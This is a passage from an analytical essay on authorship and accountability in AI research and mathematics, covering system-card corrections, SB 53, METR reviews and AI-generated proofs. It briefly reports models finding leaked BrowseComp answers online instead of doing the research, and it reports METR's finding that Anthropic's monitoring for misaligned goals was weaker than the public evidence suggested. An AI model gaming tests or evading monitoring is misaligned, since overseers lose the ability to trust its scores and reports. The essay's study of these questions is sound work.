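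Al-Dahle acted somewhat like a guarantor by putting his own name to the denial, but readers could not check it without the training data. The anonymous writer apparently wanted the right not to sign, which physicists at CMS have. But Meta seems never to have published a technical report for Llama 4, so there was no author list to leave the writer off.

### Invented references

Any author can check for some kinds of mistakes. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them (about 1%). The authors had presumably let a language model write the references, and neither they nor the reviewers had looked them up. GPTZero benefits from the publicity, but anyone can confirm its findings by searching for the cited titles.

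The organisers replied that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is true, since an experiment can be sound even if a citation is false. But a reference takes only a minute to check, and a team that didn't check may have been careless elsewhere too.

The preprint server arXiv is stricter and applies the first rule. Under its code of conduct, every author is fully responsible for everything in a paper, whatever tool produced it. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty for papers with invented references or other clear signs that nobody had checked a language model's output. Their authors face a one-year ban, and afterwards arXiv will accept their work only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it.

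For a team of five, the ban is strict but fair. If the paper has 40 references, each author can check eight. On a report with 500 names, the ban has the same drawback as ICML's shared penalties, since one colleague's invented reference could get the other 499 banned. The ban also can't affect a company that publishes its report only on its own website.

### How Anthropic corrects its system cards

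A company that answers alone for a report can still correct its mistakes openly. Anthropic puts a dated list of changes at the front of its system cards, and one correction closely resembles the leaked-question case. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had stated that the company trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, but the training data also included the public test puzzles. In an entry dated 24 November 2025, the day it released the model, Anthropic admitted that it had "incorrectly reported" this.

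The first version of the card also had a graph of scores on the public test puzzles, which the model had seen in training. Anthropic replaced those scores with ones the ARC Foundation, which runs the test, had reported for a separate set of puzzles. Anthropic had not trained on that set, so the new scores were a fairer measure.

Later corrections concerned BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some answers had leaked online, so a model could find the solution to the test instead of doing the research. In March 2026 Anthropic improved its method for detecting this and revised the scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

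| Model and test | Suspect answers newly found | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, working alone | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several copies together | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, working alone | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several copies together | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

When a model had worked alone, Anthropic simply marked the suspect answers wrong. The change in Opus 4.6's score matches three answers out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points. When several copies had worked together, Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran the questions again. Opus 4.6 still got eight of its 11 right, but Sonnet 4.6 got only five. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring setup for a model working alone, so the other results for models working alone may still be slightly too high.

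These corrections are small, but adding one word can matter more. The Opus 4.6 card first described a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after adding its first corrections, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", which is what it had originally promised. A week later it released Sonnet 4.6, which it did not consider a frontier model, with only a short analysis of sabotage risk.

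The practice continued in June 2026, when Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The card had given a limit of one million tokens (pieces of text) for a test in which the model's budget was unlimited. The change lists are specific and easy to find, so readers can see what an earlier version got wrong. But the entries include no names, so readers can't tell who made or found a mistake, or whether the same team checked the rest of the card.

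Anthropic identifies who was responsible for one decision, the choice of safety level for Opus 4.5. One team tested the model for dangerous abilities, and another criticised the first team's findings. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then chose the level. These two are in effect guarantors of the safety level, but the system card does not give anyone the same role for its benchmark scores.

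Anthropic made a more serious correction in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news article from The Next Web, that the company's filters against bioweapons had been off for 11 months in its contractors' conversations with its models. The gap affected 133 million exchanges and led Anthropic to downgrade its own verdict from February. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap from the earlier report, so the correction depended on whether the company found it and was willing to disclose it.

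### What California's law requires

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has limited what companies may say about the most serious risks. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

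Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

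Reporting an inflated score on a general mathematics test would probably not break this law, because the score has little to do with catastrophic risk. Falsely claiming that filters against bioweapons were switched on could break it, but the company would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that had tested its filters properly and missed a fault could use this defence more easily than one that had never tested them.

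Only a large developer can be fined, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith defence. SB 53 therefore follows the fourth rule. It sets no fine for individual authors and does not require a company to name any, although large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

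The law instead protects individual employees. A company may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates.

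SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who filters test questions out of training data would probably not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the result a partial success and welcomes the wider range of safety problems that employees can now report, including false statements by large developers.

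The legislature removed contractors from SB 53 when it amended the bill. This gap is significant because contractors do much of the testing and rating of models. A contractor who reported that a model answered dangerous biology questions without any filter would have no protection under the bill.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can test a company's statements without waiting for a lawsuit or a whistleblower. Anthropic has used METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, to review its risk reports. In the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". The report lists four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic published METR's review with it, so readers knew whom to ask about the argument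 and who had checked it.

The title page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, names only the company. The report includes a review by Anthropic's model Claude, which raises the separate question of whether an AI system can be responsible for anything. The identifiable human reviewers came from outside the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined for METR whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own.

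The three reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples that the company withheld from the public. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

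METR's reviewers worked from the report alone, so they could not check its account against Anthropic's records or run their own tests. They were also not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes to the review after hearing from Anthropic and kept its conclusions.

In November METR published two more documents after a review with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that by July the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

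This time readers could see less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where its access mattered most. The requested citations for both November documents give only METR's name, while the October review names three people.

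METR's criticism can also change what a company publishes, an influence that none of the 500 people on a typical contributor list has. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) then published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had described.

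### Do long lists dilute responsibility?

Critics of long author lists argue that when hundreds of people share responsibility, nobody is really responsible. Petersen and colleagues warn that responsibility tends to be unclear in large, hierarchical projects with many leaders. They add that an experimental error may be hard to trace to any one person, whereas fraud can sometimes be entirely the principal investigator's doing.

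Sharing responsibility for a score can make it more or less likely to be checked, depending on how much each person relaxes. Suppose that someone solely responsible for a score would have a 50% chance of checking it. If ten people share the job and each is a tenth as likely to check (5%), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. If each has a 20% chance of checking, that figure rises to 89%. Adding authors can therefore make a report safer, but only if they can check the result and feel some duty to do so.

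One reply to the worry that long author lists dilute responsibility is that most people on a company's list never had any. The company decided which tests to run, which scores to report and when to publish. The rules for Llama 3, Imagen 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not require the people listed to have read the report. An engineer who spent three months cleaning data could not have stopped publication, and she might have learned about a misleading score only after the report came out.

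The reply is convincing for most of the 500. The cases also offer little evidence that shorter author lists would fix the problem. Llama 4 had no official author list, but it was no easier to find out who had chosen the misleading version. Anthropic's system cards name nobody, yet the company corrected them within weeks.

But the reply doesn't excuse the people who controlled the text. In the leaked-question case, the manager who printed the score could have asked for a test on new questions first. Naming that manager as guarantor would give outsiders someone to ask and the manager a reason to check. Companies may object that rivals would recruit their guarantors or that critics would harass them. Naming a senior executive who is already publicly known would address much of this, as long as that person can withhold a result. If a company named a junior researcher without that power, it would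 mainly be choosing in advance whom to blame.

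## 2026: companies and AI systems named as authors

Rules about who is responsible for a paper assume that people did the work. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems with little human help, and it became unclear whose names belonged on the proofs. The candidates were the company that owned the model, the staff who ran it and checked its output, and the model. Mathematicians whose earlier ideas the models had used also wanted credit.

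### May: a proof signed "OpenAI"

The Erdős unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician whom OpenAI had asked to comment, wrote that no earlier proof by an AI had come close to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

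The paper's only author was "OpenAI". When a blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported this in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and agreed with Bubeck about this paper. He compared it with ATLAS's Higgs boson paper, which lists only the collaboration on its author line.

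The comparison supports a long list of names better than it supports a bare company name, because ATLAS named almost 3,000 people at the end of its paper. Fortnow himself thought that if OpenAI published the proof formally, it should list everyone who had worked on the model and name at least one person to handle legal questions. If Bubeck is right that the credit belongs to everyone who built the model, each of them needs some record of it.

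Fortnow proposed a different rule for models that anyone can use. Once a company releases a model, the model becomes a tool, and someone who solves a problem with it should disclose its role but need not add the company as an author. This rule is practical, but the same proof from the same prompt could have different authors before and after the release.

Fortnow found other cases harder. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved OpenAI's result in his own paper. Mathematicians often merge such papers, but Fortnow could think of no way to sign a merged one except as "Sawin and OpenAI". He also imagined a researcher who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student has mostly been pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. He thought the student should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange for the researcher to sign it alone.

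### June: the Leiden Declaration

On 2 June a working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The group holds that a mathematical result should have specific authors who take credit for discovering it and responsibility for its correctness, and that both should stay with people rather than automated systems. The group also writes that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

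Mathematicians who use AI are solely responsible for the correctness of the argument and for complete and accurate citations. Models often reproduce ideas without their sources, so authors must try to find those sources and say so in the paper if they can't. Each paper should also have a section disclosing the tools and computing it relied on. The group wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements.

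Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University and a member of the group, defended the position in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He called it a political statement rather than a deduction from a universal concept of an author. That makes the position easier to defend, because mathematicians can choose to reserve credit for people if they use credit to decide whom to train and hire. But others can reasonably choose differently, and several mathematicians told Harris they had not signed because they believed an AI system that produced a valid proof should sometimes count as its author.

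### August: responsibility without authorship

OpenAI took the opposite position in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An early version of its Astra model had solved or made progress on ten long-standing problems, and the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's usual prices. OpenAI argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

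This separates credit from responsibility, the two functions of a byline, which publishers' rules keep together. The COPE (2023) position statement gives three reasons why an AI tool cannot be an author: it can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. A company can do all three, so these reasons apply to Astra but not to OpenAI. ACM rules out both because it requires each author to be an identifiable human being.

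| | Can an AI system be an author? | Can a company's name stand alone? | What must authors disclose about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | No | No: results have specific, human authors | All use, in a separate section |
| COPE | No | Not covered by the 2023 statement | Use in writing, images, data collection and analysis |
| ACM | No | No | Use in the research, described in the methods section |

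ACM used to require disclosure of AI-written text too, but it had dropped that requirement by June 2026. The updated clauses, which the computing education conference SIGCSE TS quotes in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, instead hold every named author accountable for problematic content, whatever its source. ACM can reject or retract the whole paper.

Harris points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. That might be difficult, because ACM also requires each author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. OpenAI said its staff could answer for the proofs but had not produced the arguments. If ACM took that account literally, it might find no eligible author. ACM could sensibly resolve this by counting checking a proof and making it understandable as intellectual work.

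Although OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the results, mathematicians soon complained that two of the most exciting ones used earlier ideas without citing them properly. Their complaints appeared in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result concerned how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its central argument came from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and he accused OpenAI of misconduct.

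The other result answered a question about groups, a kind of mathematical structure. It showed that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. The key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity, where OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems for at least a decade. OpenAI corrected that wording and promised small updates to the paper.

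The complaints do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of Miller's argument and hid it. But not knowing would be a weak excuse under the Leiden rules, which require authors who use AI to look for its sources. OpenAI had checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step but does not identify whose idea it was.

### September: the Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. In the "forced" version of either problem, a smooth outside force also acts on the fluid.

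Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been collaborating privately on forced fluid-flow problems. They used several AI models to extend a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster publicly credited with the basic idea. On 7 September they released a proof that forced Euler flows can break down. OpenAI published a proof for forced Navier–Stokes flows the next day.

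In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof by 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI then contacted the pair, and Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck on 6 September. The two men's accounts, which TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets side by side, differ on several points:

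| Question | Buckmaster | OpenAI and Bubeck |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have signed the Navier–Stokes paper? | He would have written it up alone; Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship | Buckmaster could have been lead author of a rewrite; Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work |
| How much did people contribute? | A whole team had worked on it, although Bubeck had first spoken of very little human input | The team lacked the expertise to contribute to the mathematics |
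| Why did Bubeck ask about Buckmaster's career? | It was a threat | It was an "extremely poor choice of words", for which he apologised |
| Did OpenAI use the pair's drafts? | He had put them into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and got no answer about training | Nobody saw them, but de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products may have helped to improve its models, though this is unlikely |

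TNW could not verify either account of the private conversations, but the two accounts may differ less on authorship than they seem to. Bubeck says he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not sign. Buckmaster also describes the offer as being about the Navier–Stokes paper, not the pair's paper on Euler.

Even on Bubeck's version, the offer is hard to justify under any authorship rule. Buckmaster says he had not seen the proof. If his earlier work with Alpöge qualified him for authorship, it also qualified Alpöge, since neither ICMJE nor ACM excludes people because of their employer. The offer is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that human authorship would misrepresent a machine-made proof. In the company's defence, the paper would have acknowledged that a model had found the result, and making about 100 pages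 of machine-made proof readable would have been real work.

According to OpenAI's own account, its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and added easier problems, including Euler. When the agents solved the unforced Euler problem, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Bubeck could still be right that his team contributed no mathematics, but the first ICMJE criterion includes contributing to the design of the work, so some of these people would have a claim to authorship.

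The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. It adds that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. OpenAI maintains that its proofs differ significantly from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge. At a press briefing that Scientific American covered, Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and in a totally different way.

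The known dates don't show whether the pair's drafts helped to train the model. The pair made their main advance on 15 August, and OpenAI says it has been training the new model since 28 August. According to TNW, it would help to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data.

OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

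### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration when Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

One of the medallists' complaints is that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on how AI affects science, quotes their charge that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The medallists also argue more broadly that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing answers could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop.

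Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warns that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. The Human Genome Project's laboratories faced a similar risk when they released data every day, but a rival then needed months to write the analysis, whereas OpenAI's agents needed less than four days.

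The declaration was itself written in a hurry. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that the medallists had not had time to consult more widely. Pachter (2026) pointed out the irony in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*. Pachter accepts the criticism of the companies but thinks that mathematicians have not taken good care of students and ideas either. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. He argued that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's proof, but that this is already true of some human proofs.

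Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees with much of the declaration and accepts that mathematics faces a crisis. His main objection is to the claim that understanding is the primary goal. Some mathematicians, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems rather than the reverse, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that the community might become bitterly divided. Neither objection defends the way OpenAI handled credit. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

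### Human names on a machine's proof

Buckmaster and Alpöge put their own names to a proof that AI models had largely produced. Buckmaster openly said that they had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex throughout, and that the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. They checked it with Lean on 22 August, then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. They would have preferred to spend weeks on the text but felt pressed to publish, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could only be described as "AI slop".

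This openness answers OpenAI's objection that human authorship misrepresents a machine's work, because no one who reads Buckmaster's account will think the pair wrote the proof unaided. Signing the proof also gives readers specific people to ask about a mistake or a missing citation. According to TNW, Bubeck says the pair admitted also using internal Anthropic models. If they did, Fortnow's distinction between released and unreleased models might give Anthropic a claim to share the byline.

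A drawback of signing this way is that bibliographies will name Buckmaster and Alpöge but leave out the disclosure, just as they leave out the levels and tasks in long contributor lists. A hiring committee that counts papers would also give the two authors the same credit as if they had found the proof without a model.

### Should an AI system be an author?

The best argument for naming an AI system as an author is accuracy. If a byline is meant to show who had the ideas, and a model had them, a byline listing only people is wrong. One reader of Harris's post suggested allowing AI systems as co-authors. ACM already holds every human author responsible for the whole paper, so people would still be responsible for all of it if a model were added.

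A second argument is that people hide their AI use when they get no credit for disclosing it. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a poster at ICML 2026, cites an estimate, from a study of 950,000 papers, that 9–16% of computer science papers used AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. In a survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% reported it. Caparelli Piochi opposes AI authorship, but argues that a ban without some other form of credit encourages researchers to claim the model's work as their own.

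The main argument against naming AI systems as authors is that an author must be able to answer for the work. An AI system can't testify in a misconduct investigation or lose its job for inventing data. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, adds that such systems can't be morally responsible for what they contribute. Another reader of Harris's post argued that credit for a paper's strengths should go to whoever takes the blame for its faults, and that blaming software changes nothing.

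This argument has a weakness, because publishers already list some authors who can't take responsibility for a paper. ACM, for example, lets a person who dies before publication remain an author, with the family's or estate's permission. Unlike a model, though, that person could have accepted responsibility while alive.

It is also unclear what "Astra" in a byline would refer to. About 10,000 agents worked in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, almost twice as many as the 5,154 physicists on the record-setting Higgs paper, and OpenAI replaced the underlying model with a further trained version partway through. The name would identify a product more than a contributor, and each citation would advertise that product. The Leiden group already objects to companies using mathematics as advertising.

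A model gains nothing from credit, since it doesn't apply for jobs or grants. Readers need an accurate account of what the model did, and a prominent statement can give them that even if the model isn't listed as an author. The case against AI authors is therefore stronger than the case for them, provided that the human authors disclose the model's part.

### Four levels of disclosure

Journals and conferences often ask only whether the authors used AI, so correcting grammar and discovering a proof can lead to the same answer. Caparelli Piochi proposes four levels instead:

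| Level | What the AI does | Credit it gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | Citation or a mention in the methods section | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests options, from which people choose | Acknowledgement with details of the model | A language model used for brainstorming |
| 3. Collaborator | Proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, which people validate | A structured statement of its contribution | AI "co-scientists" |
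| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish | A compulsory section on its contribution, plus a statement of human accountability | Autonomous laboratories |

At levels 3 and 4, the paper would have to identify the system, describe its role and known limits, and explain how people validated its work. Named individuals would take responsibility for specific parts. If nobody can explain how a model reached its result, the authors would be responsible for the checks they designed and carried out, for reporting the limits of those checks honestly, and for the decision to publish.

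In mathematics, those checks would have to include a search for earlier work. OpenAI's packing proof passed a computer check, but Miller still found that credit was missing.

The Euler proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge doesn't fit a single level of the scheme. A model wrote the first full version, which suggests level 4, but the pair had chosen the approach and then validated the result, as at level 3. The proposal also assumes that the more autonomous a system is, the harder its reasoning is to follow. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes were highly autonomous, yet anyone can check their proof step by step in Lean. It would be simpler to ask separately who had the main idea, who checked it and who searched the literature.

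Any such scheme depends on authors being honest. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that received about 50% more papers than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read only its polished opening pages, and the people who submitted another admitted that they had never read it. SODA required authors to disclose their use of AI, but its rule was vague, and people who broke it rarely faced any penalty. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and he began his essay with one about his own use of AI.

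*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a future chair of an ACM conference, predicts that such statements will soon be as uninformative as saying that one used software. The writer, who disclosed that an AI had written most of the post, would prefer that researchers keep logs of prompts, code changes and failed attempts for others to inspect. Logs would reveal more than a level from 1 to 4 and are harder to invent afterwards. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and TNW lists releasing the agents' logs as one of the things that could settle the dispute with Buckmaster.

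## How credit affects which safety work gets done

A safety researcher at an AI company can often choose between several useful tasks, but some help her career more than others. She can write a first-author paper if she finds a new way past a model's safeguards, but a month spent checking a colleague's result or reading alerts about possible misuse will probably leave her with little to show a future employer. If many researchers choose the work that brings credit, some dangers will get too much attention and others too little. There is well-developed theory behind this worry but little evidence from AI safety.

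### Two researchers and two problems

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, model researchers who each choose one problem and want as much credit as possible. Solving a problem earns credit equal to its importance, and people who solve it separately share that credit equally. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, write this as a formula. If *k* researchers work on a problem worth *w*, and each has a chance *p* of solving it, the expected value of their work is

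*w* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

and each of them expects an equal part of it as credit.

Suppose finding a new attack on AI models (problem A) is worth 10, and finding a better way to detect misuse (problem B) is worth 6. Two researchers each have a 1/2 chance of solving whichever problem they work on.

| Who works on what | Expected value in total | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 | 3.75 each |
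| One on each | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 for A, 3 for B |
| Both on B | 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 | 2.25 each |

The two researchers would do best overall by splitting up, but if both start on A, neither wants to leave, because moving to B would cut her expected credit from 3.75 to 3. The second person on A adds only 2.5 to the expected total, since the first might have solved the problem anyway. She still expects 3.75 in credit because some of it would otherwise have gone to her colleague.

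One remedy is to give B more credit than it is worth. If B's credit exceeds 7.5, a researcher working on B alone expects more than 3.75, so one of the two will switch to B. But if it exceeds about 13.3, both would work on B, which is the worst outcome in the table.

Kleinberg and Oren show that dividing credit unfairly can also lead researchers to work on different problems. Suppose one of the two is famous and gets most of the credit whenever both solve A. If the junior researcher's share is less than a fifth, she expects less than 3 from A and does better with B. An unfair division of credit can therefore help the field, though the junior researcher ends up with 3 instead of 3.75.

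If researchers who solve the same problem share the credit equally, crowding never loses a field more than half of the value it could have achieved. But this guarantee assumes that credit matches importance. If a field gives no credit for a problem, nobody who cares only about credit will work on it, however important it is. The guarantee also fails if everyone who solves a problem gets full credit, much as full counting credits each co-author with a whole paper. Carmon and colleagues describe a case with as many problems as researchers, where anyone who tries a problem is certain to solve it and one problem is worth slightly more than the rest. Everyone chooses that problem, and the others go unsolved.

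Fear of being beaten to a result has the opposite effect. If a researcher lost more than 3 points for failing while a rival succeeded on the same problem, one of the two would leave problem A. Carmon and colleagues prove that, for equally able researchers, a well-chosen penalty of this kind limits the worst possible loss to less than a third.

The model leaves out a lot. Company managers assign much of the work, and many people go into AI safety because they worry about the dangers, not because they want credit. The model applies best to researchers who choose their own projects and will soon need another job.

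### Effort moves toward what people can measure

Many researchers also have several tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can then be better, even if the scores are accurate. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the less an employer should reward other tasks that compete for the same hours.

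A safety team's manager can count papers but can't count the incidents that good monitoring prevented. If promotion depends on papers, time spent on monitoring reduces a researcher's chances of promotion, even if they think monitoring matters more. The effect is weaker when the two kinds of work help each other, for example when a strange alert leads to a research question.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another.

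### How much credit each kind of work earns

The table sorts safety work by the credit it is likely to earn. The sorting is based on the customs for naming people, not on a survey.

| Kind of work | Who gets named | Likely credit outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper | Each author, usually with the main contributor first | High: easy to find, cite and count |
| Evaluation in a system card | Nobody, or one name among hundreds | Low, unless a colleague vouches for the person |
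| Replication or negative result | The authors, if they publish it | Usually less than for the original discovery |
| Monitoring and incident work | Usually nobody | Very low: success often means that nothing happened |
| Forum post | The writer, sometimes under a pseudonym | Good among safety researchers, little elsewhere |
| Statement across laboratories | Everyone who signs | Some for the people who led it, little for each signature |

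Evaluation work loses the most credit relative to its importance. A company may rely partly on a test for dangerous abilities when deciding whether to release a model, but the person who designed the test can't use an unsigned Claude system card to show that the work was hers. The three METR reviewers who signed their October review of Anthropic's risk report get clearer public credit for checking the company's safety claims than the staff who ran the tests.

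Long author lists suit statements across laboratories well, because a signature shows agreement and not how much work someone did. The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. It carried weight because its authors came from rival companies, although researchers cite it as "Korbak et al." Similarly, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists Katherine Lee of OpenAI, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Matthew Jagielski of Anthropic, along with people from Chinese laboratories and government institutes.

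Safety fellowships give newcomers a better chance of individual credit. Programmes such as MATS and Anthropic's fellowship pair a junior researcher with an experienced mentor for several months. Their papers usually list fellows first and mentors last, as small teams do, and sometimes mention the programme only in the acknowledgements. First authorship gives the fellow the kind of paper that employers look for. The format probably also favours projects that can produce a clear result within a few months. Spending that time confirming someone else's finding is riskier for the fellow's career than for the mentor's.

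### What counts of safety papers show

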